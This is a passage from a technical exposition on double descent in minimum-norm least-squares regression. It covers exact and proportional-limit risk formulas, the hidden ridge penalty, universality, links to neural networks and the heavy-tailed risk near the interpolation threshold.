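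Adding the features in order of importance gives a very different curve. The risk falls to 0.05 at p = 22. It descends again past the threshold, but only to 0.19, at p = 45. By then the model contains more than 99% of the signal. Further features add almost no signal and dilute the coefficients of the important ones, so the risk climbs to 0.60.

The largest model therefore has an advantage in this example only because we don't know which features matter. Someone who knew their order could reach a risk about twelve times lower with 22 features. Belkin and colleagues make a similar distinction between scientific and medical studies, where researchers select features for good reasons, and image or speech recognition, where features are plentiful but individually weak. Most real problems probably fall in between, since we often have a rough ranking of the features.

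The risk curve has a similar shape when the features are not Gaussian. In a second noiseless model in the same paper, the features are entries of a discrete Fourier transform. With D = 1,024 features and about n = 256 samples, the simulated risk peaks near p = 256 and falls to about 0.75, or 1 − n/D, when the model uses all the features.

Francis Bach analyses minimum-norm least squares on m random projections of the features, each of which combines all the features, instead of on a subset of them. In the high-dimensional limit, the variance diverges at m = n and then falls, as in the formulas above. The bias also diverges at m = n and then falls, whereas the bias term r²(1 − n/p) in the full model has no peak. This difference arises partly because signal that the fitted model cannot express disturbs the fit as noise does but may be counted as bias.

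### Exact expressions for correlated features

Above the threshold, whitening the features changes the predictions, so the expected risk depends on the covariance matrix Σ. The row space also tends to align with the directions in which the features vary most, so the symmetry argument for the bias does not apply. For general Σ, neither the mean of P nor the mean of (X'X)⁺ has a known closed form.

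Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2019), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, get round this by changing how the samples arise. Their surrogate design differs from ordinary independent sampling in two ways when n is below p:

- The sample size K is random. It starts as a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 1/λ, for a λ defined below.
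- Each possible data set has its probability multiplied by the determinant of XX' and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The determinant of XX' is the squared volume of the box that the sample vectors span. It is small when some samples are nearly linear combinations of others, so the weighting makes such data sets rare. If K exceeds p, the determinant is zero and the data set never occurs. The weighting also changes the distribution of K, and the value of λ that makes the average sample size exactly n is the solution of

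n = Tr(Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹).

For isotropic features with n = 100 and p = 200, K has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7.

The determinant makes the averages tractable because it cancels the matrix inverse. The product det(XX')·Tr((XX')⁻¹) equals the sum, over all samples, of the determinant with that sample removed. This sum involves no division, so none of its terms can diverge. The Poisson distribution accounts for the missing sample because, for a Poisson variable K with mean 1/λ, the average of K·g(K − 1) is 1/λ times the average of g(K), for any function g for which these averages exist. The expected value of Tr((XX')⁻¹) is therefore 1/λ, apart from a small correction for the limit K ≤ p.

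The expected squared distance between the estimate and β under the surrogate design is

λβ'(Σ + λI)⁻¹β + σ²(1 − α)/λ,

where α, the determinant of Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹, is the correction and is usually negligible away from the threshold. This is exact for every finite n below p and needs only mild conditions on the feature distribution. At n = p the expected squared distance is σ²·Tr(Σ⁻¹), and Dereziński and colleagues give a similar closed form for n above p.

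With isotropic features, λ = (p − n)/n, so the surrogate design can be compared directly with independent Gaussian samples. The bias is r²(1 − n/p) in both cases. The variance is σ²(1 − α)·n/(p − n) under the surrogate design and σ²n/(p − n − 1) under Gaussian sampling. At n = 100 and p = 200, these are 1.00σ² and 1.01σ². At p = 102 they are about 43σ² and 100σ², and at p = 100 the surrogate variance is 100σ² while the Gaussian variance is infinite. Nearly dependent samples cause the infinite peak, and the surrogate design makes them rare, so it poorly approximates the height of the peak under ordinary sampling.

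### The ridge penalty hidden in the minimum norm

Dereziński and colleagues prove that, under the surrogate design, the minimum-norm estimator has mean (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ, which is the ridge regression solution with penalty λ and unlimited data. The estimator therefore shrinks the coefficients on average, even though it has no explicit penalty. In a direction where the features have variance v, its mean keeps a share v/(v + λ) of the signal, and these shares add up to n by the definition of λ.

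For example, suppose there are 100 samples and 300 uncorrelated features, of which 100 have variance 4 and 200 have variance 1/9. Then λ = 1, because 100 shares of 0.8 and 200 shares of 0.1 add up to 100. On average, the estimator keeps 80% of each coefficient on the high-variance features and 10% on the others. With isotropic features, it would keep a third of every coefficient. Bleeding is therefore much less severe than in the isotropic case for a signal that lies mostly in the high-variance features, and more severe for one that lies in the low-variance features.

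These expressions measure the error in the coefficients, which in general equals the excess risk only for isotropic features. Dereziński and colleagues find that when the eigenvalues of Σ decay quickly, the minimum-norm estimator can beat the zero estimator even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, which it never does with isotropic features. Because this result is about coefficient error, it does not by itself show that the estimator predicts better than always predicting zero.

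Dereziński and colleagues prove that the gap in coefficient error between the surrogate and ordinary samples vanishes in the proportional limit, away from γ = 1, if the eigenvalues of Σ stay between fixed positive bounds. In simulations with Gaussian features and four patterns of eigenvalue decay, the relative gaps in bias and variance shrank roughly in proportion to 1/p, and they conjecture that this rate holds generally. The isotropic formulas are consistent with the conjecture, since the ratio of the true variance to the surrogate variance is about 1 + 1/(p − n − 1).

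The follow-up paper *Precise expressions for random projections* (Dereziński, Liao and colleagues, 2020) proves part of what the simulations suggest. It shows that the surrogate formula for the mean of Π holds for ordinary independent samples up to a relative error of order 1/√ρ, where ρ is the trace of Σ divided by its largest eigenvalue and must exceed n by a fixed factor. The theorem covers sub-Gaussian features, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, and puts no lower limit on the eigenvalues of Σ. However, it settles only the bias, and its error rate is slower than the conjectured one.

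For the excess risk, *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) uses later approximation theorems for correlated features and ordinary independent samples. These theorems replace the random risk with a deterministic formula that is close to the true risk but no longer exact, and they give explicit error bounds at finite n and p.

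## The limit in which parameters and samples grow in proportion

When n and p grow together and p/n tends to a constant γ, the excess risk for a single feature matrix X converges to a fixed value, so there is no need to average over X. The formulas for this limit are simpler than the exact ones and also hold for many kinds of non-Gaussian features, but they are less accurate near the interpolation threshold.

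The random matrix X stays far from its mean even when it is large, but the excess risk, a single number computed from it, comes close to its own mean. Liao and Mahoney (2026) point out in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* that the same is true of many numbers computed from large random matrices.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose the p features are independent with mean zero and variance one. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance Σ is then 1, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂ spread out. In the proportional limit, the nonzero ones fill the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)² with density

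√((b − x)(x − a))/(2πγx).

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, the eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73 at γ = 0.1, and between 0.0026 and 3.80 at γ = 0.9. The lower end reaches zero at γ = 1. If γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the lower end of the nonzero eigenvalues rises again, to 0.17 at γ = 2.

For isotropic features the variance term is σ²/n times the sum of the inverse nonzero eigenvalues, so we need the mean inverse eigenvalue, m. Integrating the density gives it, but leverage is quicker. Take γ below 1, pick a training sample xᵢ, and let S be X'X computed from the other samples. Since the entries of xᵢ are independent of each other and of S, the number q = xᵢ'S⁻¹xᵢ is close to Tr(S⁻¹) when p is large. One sample hardly changes this trace, so q is close to Tr((X'X)⁻¹), which equals γm. The leverage of the sample is q/(1 + q),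 and the n leverages add up to p. Therefore

q/(1 + q) = γ, which gives q = γ/(1 − γ) and m = 1/(1 − γ).

Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, uses the same technique of removing one sample, but adds a ridge penalty to X'X. This gives the average of 1/(eigenvalue + penalty) for every penalty, which is enough to recover the whole distribution of eigenvalues.

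Above the threshold, samples and features swap roles. The matrix XX'/p is the sample covariance of p observations on n variables, so the mean of its inverse eigenvalues is 1/(1 − 1/γ). The nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ are γ times those of XX'/p, so the mean of their inverses is 1/(γ − 1).

### The limiting risk curves

Below the threshold there are p eigenvalues, so the variance is σ²γm. Above it there are n nonzero ones, so the variance is σ²/(γ − 1). Adding the bias gives

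- excess risk → σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,
- excess risk → r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the risk for a given X converges to these values with probability one if the features are independent, identically distributed and have slightly more than four finite moments. The first limit also holds for correlated features that are linear combinations of such variables, as long as the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded away from zero. The squared length of the estimator behaves much like the risk. It tends to r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it, so past the peak the fitted coefficient vector gets shorter as features are added.

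Above the threshold, the risk is below the null risk r² when r²/γ exceeds σ²/(γ − 1). With a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1 or less this never happens, and the second descent only brings the risk down towards r². With an SNR above 1, the risk drops below r² once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). It has a local minimum at

γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1),

where the derivative r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)² is zero. Substituting this γ gives a risk of σ²(2√SNR − 1), which is (r − σ)² below the null risk.

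| SNR | Beats the null risk from γ = | Minimum at γ = | Minimum risk, share of null risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 3.27 | 6 | 97% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 75% |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 19% |

When the signal is only slightly stronger than the noise, the gain is tiny and requires a very large model. Even with an SNR of 4, any γ below 0.75 gives a lower risk than the best over-parameterised γ. This comparison assumes that, at every γ, the model contains all relevant features and r² is the same.

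Hastie and colleagues also let the model leave out a share (1 + γ)^−a of the signal, so larger models leave out less. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 2, the lowest risk below the threshold is 4.59, and the lowest overall is 4.09, at γ ≈ 2.8. If a rises to 5, a few features capture most of the signal, and the lowest risk overall is 2.22, at γ ≈ 0.4, while the lowest above the threshold is 3.52. They show that when the SNR exceeds 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, the best model is over-parameterised. OLS below the threshold then never beats the null risk.

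### The limit compared with the exact expectation

For Gaussian features, the exact expected variance is its limit multiplied by 1 + 1/(|n − p| − 1), on both sides of the threshold. The exact expected bias equals its limit. With σ² = 1, the exact and limiting variances below the threshold compare as follows.

| Samples n | Parameters p | Limit | Exact expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 1.02 |
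| 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 98 | 49 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 998 | 499 | 998 |

The relative error depends only on the gap between n and p. If γ is fixed, the gap grows with n and the error shrinks like 1/n. Bach conjectures the same rate for averaged risks in random-projection models. If the gap stays at two, the exact value is twice the limit however large n is.

This is one reason why the theorems require p/n to stay away from 1. Hastie and colleagues assume a fixed minimum gap between p/n and 1, and the constants in their error bounds depend on that gap. Away from the threshold, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ stays well above zero, so the sum of inverse eigenvalues is an average over many terms, none of which dominates. At p = n, the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/n², and its inverse alone makes up a sizeable part of the sum. The variance then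 depends heavily on one or two eigenvalues and fluctuates from one X to the next, even for very large n.

Mourtada notes that convergence with probability one also does not determine the expected risk. Rare values of X can dominate an expectation. For example, features that take the values 1 and −1 satisfy the conditions of the theorem, but two columns of X can coincide, so the minimax risk is infinite for every n.

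### Correlated features

Above the threshold, the limit depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and on how β lines up with its eigenvectors. Hastie and colleagues first define a number c₀ as the solution of

1 − 1/γ = average of 1/(1 + c₀γs) over the eigenvalues s of Σ.

This is a fixed-point equation, which usually has to be solved numerically. It is easier to interpret in terms of κ = 1/(c₀γ), because it then becomes

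n = Tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹).

κ is the hidden ridge penalty that Dereziński and colleagues found with their surrogate design, and the shares s/(s + κ) again show how much of the signal the estimator keeps on average in each direction. Bach writes the limits in terms of the sum of the squared shares,

df₂ = Tr(Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²).

The predicted variance and bias are

- variance = σ²·df₂/(n − df₂),
- bias = κ²β'Σ(Σ + κI)⁻²β · n/(n − df₂).

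The variance is very large when df₂ is close to n, which happens if the estimator keeps nearly all of the signal in n directions and almost nothing elsewhere. Both df₂ and the variance are small if the estimator instead keeps a little of the signal in each of many directions.

The factor before the dot in the bias is the average signal loss, B₀. A direction with variance s and coefficient b contributes sb² to the variance of the responses, and the estimator misses a share κ/(s + κ) of that coefficient. The factor n/(n − df₂) arises because the fit must still reproduce the missed signal on the training samples, which disturbs the other coefficients just as noise would. The total squared error on new data, including irreducible noise, is (σ² + B₀)/(1 − df₂/n), so missed signal and noise contribute to it in the same way.

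With isotropic features, κ = γ − 1 and df₂ = n/γ, so the variance is σ²/(γ − 1) and the bias is r²(1 − 1/γ), as before. This check is useful because the general variance formula in the preprint by Hastie and colleagues omits a factor c₀ that appears in their later formula for a special case. As printed, the general formula would give σ²γ for isotropic features.

For a given n and p, the shares add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Unequal feature variances therefore always increase the variance term. They also lower the hidden penalty relative to the average feature variance. Lee and Lee prove a bound equivalent to κ being at most γ − 1 times the average eigenvalue of Σ. Correlated features can still give a lower risk than isotropic ones, but only by reducing the bias.

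In the earlier example with 100 samples, 100 features of variance 4 and 200 of variance 1/9, the shares are 0.8 and 0.1, so df₂ = 66. The variance is 1.94σ², compared with 0.5σ² for 300 isotropic features. Suppose σ² = 1 and the signal contributes 4 to the variance of the responses, so the null risk is 4.

| Location of the signal | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-variance features | 0.47 | 1.94 | 2.41 |
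| Isotropic features, for comparison | 2.67 | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| Low-variance features | 9.53 | 1.94 | 11.47 |

In the last case the bias alone is more than twice the null risk, so the estimator would do worse than predicting zero even without noise. The fit puts most of the signal on the wrong features, which vary a lot at new points.

If β has no particular relation to Σ, for example because its direction is random, the bias is r²κ/γ and the risk curve looks much like the isotropic one. Hastie and colleagues prove the general formulas for features of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries and the eigenvalues of Σ lie between fixed positive bounds. Their theorem applies at finite n and p, with an error of at most a constant times n^(−1/7), though they expect the true error to be closer to n^(−1/2).

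### Risk that falls throughout the over-parameterised range

In the latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues, the response depends on d hidden variables z and the statistician sees only p noisy measurements of them:

y = θ'z + ξ, and xⱼ = wⱼ'z + uⱼ for j = 1, …, p.

The hidden variables and the measurement errors uⱼ are all independent with variance one, and each wⱼ has length one. The weight vectors are spread evenly over the d hidden dimensions, with d smaller than p. The covariance Σ then has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d equal to 1. The best coefficient vector β lies entirely in the high-variance directions.

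The features never determine z exactly, so part of θ'z acts as noise with variance |θ|²d/(p + d). The formulas above give the following values for n = 400, d = 20, |θ| = 1 and no other noise (ξ = 0).

| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0660 | 0.0669 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0255 | 0.0268 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0031 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |

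The risk keeps falling towards about 0.0026, while the null risk stays close to 1. These values are relative to the best predictor that uses the same p features, which also improves as p grows. Averages over 100 simulated data sets agree well with the predicted curves.

With isotropic features, each new feature adds a new direction, and the estimator keeps a shrinking share of the signal. In the latent-space model, each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 variables. The large eigenvalues and κ both grow roughly in proportion to p, so the estimator keeps about 95% of the signal however many features there are. As p grows, the measurement errors also average out, and the fit spreads the remaining noise over more low-variance directions. Unlike in the isotropic case, there is therefore a reason to prefer a very large model, provided the features are many noisy measurements of a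 few underlying variables.

### Which features share the same limits

Universality means that the limit depends on the distribution of the features only through their means and covariances. The theorems above establish it for independent features with enough finite moments. Similar results exist beyond least squares. In *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, El Karoui (2013) derived the proportional limit for robust regression, which replaces the squared error with another loss. His proof assumes independent features but doesn't require them to be Gaussian.

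The features do not always need to be independent. Hastie and colleagues study random nonlinear features x = φ(Wz), the output of a neural network layer with random weights. Here z has d independent Gaussian entries, W is a random p × d matrix and φ acts on each entry separately. When p is much larger than d, the features are highly dependent. If φ is quadratic, for instance, the first 2d features determine z and therefore all the others.

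Even so, the variance above the threshold tends to σ²/(γ − 1), and the bias averaged over a random β tends to r²(1 − 1/γ), whatever the ratio of d to n. The proof uses ridge regression, first taking n, p and d to infinity and then taking the penalty to zero. The theorem requires φ to be purely nonlinear, meaning that φ(G) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with G for a standard Gaussian G. The covariance between two different features is then only of order 1/d, so the features are nearly isotropic. In simulations with n = 200, d between 100 and 400 and φ a shifted and rescaled absolute value, the risks agreed closely with the limit.

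If φ also has a linear part, each feature is the sum of a linear function of z and a remainder uncorrelated with z. Replacing the remainder with independent noise gives the latent-space model. Liao and Mahoney call such a replacement a linear equivalent when it leaves the quantity of interest, such as the squared error, unchanged in the limit. They describe linear equivalents for networks with one or more hidden layers.

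When the statistician fits m random projections of the p original features, the prediction problem stays the same as m changes. Bach objects that most of the earlier analysis by Hastie and colleagues compares different problems. For m below n, the variance is σ²m/(n − m), the usual limit with m in place of p, whatever Σ is. The bias is

κₘβ'Σ(Σ + κₘI)⁻¹β/(1 − m/n), where κₘ solves Tr(Σ(Σ + κₘI)⁻¹) = m.

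As m grows, the projections capture more of the signal, so the numerator falls, but dividing by 1 − m/n amplifies the part they miss. When the eigenvalues are unequal, these opposing effects can make the bias follow the textbook U-shaped curve as m varies. In an experiment with n = 200, p = 400 and the k-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/k, the average simulated bias had this shape and closely followed the formula.

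For m above n, the bias and variance are those of the minimum-norm fit on all p original features, plus extra terms proportional to n/(m − n). The risk therefore falls steadily towards that of the full fit, reaching it only in the limit of infinite m. With isotropic features and p = 2n, the variance is 2σ² at m = p and tends to σ² as m grows. Bach notes that one can compute the full fit instead.

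Universality fails for some ordinary features, such as those formed by multiplying each sample's whole feature vector by its own random factor ζ, where ζ² has mean one. This leaves the covariance unchanged but makes some samples' feature vectors long and others short. Statisticians call such features elliptical and use them for financial data, for example, where a common factor moves many variables at once. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) recounts that El Karoui used elliptical features to refute universality claims in random matrix theory. He and his co-authors also showed that in robust regression the limiting length of the estimate depends on the distribution of ζ.

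The leverage argument shows what happens in least squares. Let γ = 1/2 and let ζ² be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. For a sample with factor ζ, q is now close to ζ²Q, where Q = Tr((X'X)⁻¹). The leverages must still average 1/2:

½·0.2Q/(1 + 0.2Q) + ½·1.8Q/(1 + 1.8Q) = ½.

The solution is Q = 5/3, so the excess risk tends to 1.67σ² instead of σ². The short samples have leverage 0.25 and the long ones 0.75. Above the threshold, rescaling the samples leaves their span, and therefore the bias, unchanged, but it multiplies the variance by the mean of 1/ζ², which is about 2.8 here.

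Below the threshold, the limiting expected risk of OLS can be higher than the standard curve σ²γ/(1 − γ) but not lower, because Mourtada's lower bound for any feature distribution tends to this value. Mourtada also proves a partial converse, that if the minimax risk reaches this limit, the leverage of a single sample must converge to γ. Independent features meet this condition because their vectors all have nearly the same length when p is large. Real data often do not, and the standard curve is then likely to underestimate the risk.

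### From linear regression to neural networks

Hastie and colleagues connect these results to neural networks in two steps. Let f(z; w) be the output of a network with p weights w for an input z. If training starts at w₀ and moves the weights only slightly, to w₀ + b, and the initial output is close to zero, then

f(z; w₀ + b) ≈ ∇f(z; w₀)'b,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The network is then a linear model whose features are the p entries of this gradient, although it can still be highly nonlinear in z. Gradient descent starting at b = 0 finds the minimum-norm interpolator if there is one. Earlier papers proved that this approximation is accurate for some over-parameterised networks with suitably scaled weights, a regime known as lazy training.

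The second step assumes universality and replaces the gradient features with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance. If the assumption holds, the formulas for correlated features predict the network's risk, including the peak at p = n and the effect of the signal's alignment with Σ. Hastie and colleagues describe universality as a hypothesis that theorems confirm in several examples, and they do not expect it to hold for every network and data distribution. The elliptical example suggests that it could fail if gradients are much longer for some inputs than for others.

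The argument also applies only to networks whose features stay close to their random starting point. In ordinary training, the earlier layers' weights change as the network learns features from the data. Σ and the signal's alignment with it then depend on the training sample, but every formula here assumes they are fixed. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolator behaves. The linear theory proves that a peak and a second descent can occur without feature learning, but it cannot predict the size of either in a network that learns its features.

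## How far the risk of one training sample can lie from the expected risk

With Gaussian features and noisy responses, the expected excess risk is infinite at p = n, even though it is finite conditional on any full-rank X. For example, with one sample and one standard normal feature x, the variance is σ²/x², which has a median of about 2.2σ². It exceeds 100σ² when |x| is below 0.1, which happens 8% of the time, and 10,000σ² when |x| is below 0.01, which happens 0.8% of the time. Because a variance 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer, the rarest samples contribute the most to the average, and it diverges.

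The same thing happens in larger problems. With isotropic features, the variance is σ² times the sum of 1/sₖ² over the nonzero singular values sₖ of X. If a single sₖ is close to zero, its term can be larger than all the others combined.

### The tail at fixed n and p

Write g = |p − n| for the distance from the interpolation threshold. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, prove that for fixed n and p and large x,

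P(excess risk > bias + σ²x) is of order x^{−(g+1)/2}.

More precisely, the probability lies between two constant multiples of this power. The excess risk here is averaged over the noise and over a β of random direction, so only X varies and the bias is constant.

The proof uses the same remainders as the derivation of the Gaussian formula. The sum of 1/sₖ² equals the sum of 1/Dᵢ², where Dᵢ is the length of the remainder of the i-th column of X (below the threshold) or the i-th row (above it). Each remainder lies in a space of g + 1 dimensions. A ball of radius t in that space has volume proportional to t^{g+1}, so the probability that Dᵢ is below t is of the same order. If one remainder is shorter than 1/√x, the sum exceeds x. Conversely, if a sum of q terms exceeds x, at least one term exceeds x/q. Both events have probability of order x^{−(g+1)/2}, so the probability that the sum exceeds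 x is also of that order.

In *Tails of Condition Number Distributions*, Edelman and Sutton derive the same exponent for Gaussian features in a different way. They show that the probability that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value exceeds x falls like x^{−(g+1)}. The variance depends on the square of the smallest singular value, so its exponent is half as large, (g+1)/2. They also show that when the ratio is very large, the smallest eigenvalue is almost independent of the others.

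The expected risk is finite only if the exponent (g + 1)/2 exceeds 1, so it is infinite exactly when g is 0 or 1. The risk has a finite variance across training samples only if the exponent exceeds 2, which requires g to be at least 4. The moments of the inverse Wishart matrix confirm both conditions. The formula that Matsumoto (2010), in *General moments of the inverse real Wishart distribution and orthogonal Weingarten functions*, gives for the k-th moments requires g > 2k − 1, which means g ≥ 2 for the mean and g ≥ 4 for the variance. Summing his second moments over the diagonal of the matrix gives the variance of the Gaussian risk across training samples,

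2σ⁴·q(N − 1)/(g(g − 1)²(g − 3)),

where q is the smaller and N the larger of n and p. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, this gives the following values.

| Parameters p | Tail exponent | Expected risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.5 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 5.5 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95 | 3 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| 96 | 2.5 | 32 | 23 |
| 97 | 2 | 48.5 | infinite |
| 98 | 1.5 | 98 | infinite |
| 99 | 1 | infinite | undefined |
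| 100 | 0.5 | infinite | undefined |

At p = 50, the risk for almost every training sample is within a few percent of the expected risk, but at p = 96 the standard deviation of the risk across training samples is 70% of the expected risk.

If β is fixed, the bias above the threshold also varies with X. It never exceeds r², so it cannot produce a heavy tail, but in ordinary samples it can vary more than the variance term does. With n = 100, p = 200, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.2, ten times that of the variance term.

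The theorem assumes the entries of X are independent draws from one distribution, whose density is bounded and stays above a positive constant near zero. Zhu and Lu tested it on matrices whose smaller dimension was 6, with 200,000 draws per setting. For Gaussian entries and g = 0, 1, 3 and 5, the fitted exponents were 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, and the predictions were 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The fit is worst at g = 5, where very large values are too rare to measure well. Laplace and uniform entries gave similar results. In the most extreme draws, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly the whole sum.

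Better-behaved features can make the tail thinner, but not arbitrarily thin. Mourtada proves that for p ≥ 2 and any feature distribution, the smallest eigenvalue of the whitened sample covariance is below t with probability at least (ct)^{n/2}, for some constant c. If X always has full rank, the probability that the risk of OLS exceeds x therefore decays no faster than a power of x.

### A typical sample at the threshold

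At p = n, the median is more informative than the mean. Alan Edelman worked out the limiting distribution of the smallest singular value s of a square Gaussian matrix, which Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, state as

P(ns² ≤ t) → 1 − exp(−t/2 − √t).

Setting the right-hand side to 1/2 gives t ≈ 0.30, so the median of 1/s² is about 3.4n. In half of all samples, 1/s² lies between 1.1n and 15n.

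The other singular values add less to the risk. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the k-th smallest squared singular value is roughly π²k²/(4n), so the inverses from k = 2 onwards sum to about n/4. A typical risk at the threshold is therefore high but finite, at a few times σ²n, or several hundred σ² when n = 100.

At p = n, about 10% of samples have a risk above 100σ²n, and about 1% have a risk above 10,000σ²n. The average of m simulated risks does not converge as m increases, because the largest of them is of order σ²nm², which makes the average grow roughly in proportion to m. The height of the peak in a plot of averages therefore depends on the number of simulations.

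One parameter away from the threshold (g = 1), the distribution of the smallest eigenvalue of X'X (or of XX', above the threshold) is known exactly. The joint density of the q eigenvalues is proportional to the product of their pairwise differences times exp(−½ × their sum). Adding t to every eigenvalue leaves the differences unchanged and multiplies the density by exp(−qt/2), so the smallest eigenvalue exceeds t with probability exp(−qt/2). At n = 100 and p = 99, the median contribution of this eigenvalue to the risk is 71σ², and the contribution exceeds 9,900σ² in only 0.5% of samples, although the expected risk is infinite.

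Tao and Vu prove that Edelman's limit also holds for other independent entries with mean zero, variance one and enough finite moments, including entries that are 1 or −1 with equal probability. In their simulation of 1,000 matrices with n = 100, the curves for these entries and for Gaussian ones were already close. The expected risk at p = n is infinite for Gaussian entries, but for entries of 1 and −1 it is finite for any fixed β, because there are only finitely many possible matrices X and the minimum-norm estimator has a finite risk for each. Two feature distributions can therefore have nearly the same typical risk at the threshold even though extremely rare samples make the mean infinite for one of them.

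### Rare samples in the proportional limit

When n and p grow in a fixed ratio γ other than 1, the risk converges to its limit, and the question becomes how quickly large deviations die out. For the minimum-norm estimator, Zhu and Lu prove that

log P(excess risk > limit + δ) ≈ −(|1 − γ|/2)·n log n

for every fixed δ > 0. The rate does not depend on δ.

The most likely way for the risk to rise by a fixed amount is for the sample covariance to have one eigenvalue of order 1/n, which adds an amount of order σ² to the variance. This happens if one remainder has a length of order 1 instead of its usual √g. The remainder lies in about |1 − γ|n dimensions, and the volume of a ball of fixed radius in d dimensions shrinks roughly like d^{−d/2}, which gives the rate above. A different δ changes the radius of the ball, but this changes the log-probability only by order n. The harder half of the proof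 shows that no other way is more likely. Making k eigenvalues this small multiplies the negative log-probability by at least about k, and raising the contribution of the larger eigenvalues is less likely still.

With a fixed ridge penalty λ, no single eigenvalue can raise the risk by a fixed amount when n is large, because an eigenvalue u adds σ²u/(n(u + λ)²) to the variance, which is at most σ²/(4λn). A positive fraction of the eigenvalues has to move instead. In the Gaussian case, the joint density of the eigenvalues has a factor for each pair, so such a move changes about n² factors. Zhu and Lu show that the log-probability of such a rise in risk is at most −cn² for some positive c that depends on λ and δ. For Gaussian features, the log-probability that the risk of the minimum-norm estimator falls a fixed amount below its limit is also of order −n², so for this estimator an unusually bad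 sample is far more likely than an unusually good one.

Both upper bounds on the upward deviations assume that the entries satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which rules out tails heavier than a Gaussian's. The minimum-norm result also requires the density conditions from the fixed-size theorem, which exclude discrete features. The simulations tested only the fixed-size tail.

These rates should not worry anyone working far from the threshold. Edelman and Sutton's bound on the smallest eigenvalue implies that, at n = 100, the probability that this eigenvalue alone lifts the variance above ten times its mean is at most about 0.5% for p = 102, at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for p = 110 and less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for p = 200. The word "fragile" in Zhu and Lu's title describes models within a few parameters of the threshold much better than heavily over-parameterised ones.

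The n log n and n² rates also depend on averaging over the noise, and neither describes the realised risk. In a single dataset, Gaussian noise has a mean square well above σ² with a probability that falls only like e^{−cn}, and such noise raises the realised risk of both estimators by a fixed amount.

### Why other interpolators have the same problem

One might hope to avoid the heavy tail by choosing a different exact fit. Zhu and Lu show that this is impossible. Suppose p > n and some method returns coefficients b with Xb = y. Since y = Xβ + ε, the error b − β must satisfy

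X(b − β) = ε.

The only solution to this equation in the row space of X is X'(XX')⁻¹ε. Every exact fit therefore has the same error in the row space, and any error in the null space adds to the squared length of the total error. For isotropic features, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at least σ²·Tr((XX')⁻¹), which is the variance of the minimum-norm estimator.

The argument holds for every fixed β and for randomised methods, and it would hold even for a method that was given β. The probability of a risk above σ²x is therefore at least of order x^{−(p−n+1)/2} for every exact linear interpolator, and the n log n rate likewise limits how fast the probability of a large risk can fall. The matching upper bounds apply only to the minimum-norm estimator, since a badly chosen interpolator can do much worse.

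### The distribution of the estimator itself

The risk is only one number computed from the estimator. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, describe the whole coefficient vector when p exceeds n by a fixed ratio. They compare it with ridge regression in a much simpler problem, in which the statistician observes

z = Σ^{1/2}β + noise,

with independent Gaussian noise in each of the p coordinates. The noise variance is (σ² + R)/n, where R is the predicted excess risk. The ridge estimate is (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ^{1/2}z, and κ is the hidden penalty from the earlier formulas for correlated features. The minimum-norm estimator behaves like this ridge estimate, so the hidden penalty describes its distribution as well as its mean and risk.

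For isotropic features, κ = γ − 1 and the ridge estimate is z/γ. In the earlier example with n = 100, p = 200, σ² = 1 and a single nonzero coefficient of 2, R is about 3 and the noise in z/γ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the estimates of the 199 zero coefficients look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.

The theorem covers any function f of the estimated coefficients that changes by no more than the distance the coefficients move, such as their distance from β. For Gaussian features, f differs from its predicted mean by ε or more with probability at most Cp·exp(−pε⁴/C), where C depends on bounds for γ, Σ, β and σ². This bound accounts for the randomness of the noise, so it applies to the realised risk of a single dataset. For other features with light tails, Han and Xu prove only a polynomial bound, slightly weaker than p^{−1/6} for fixed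 ε, and must exclude a small set of vectors β. They attribute the slower rate to their method of comparing such features with Gaussian ones.

### Expectations and high-probability bounds

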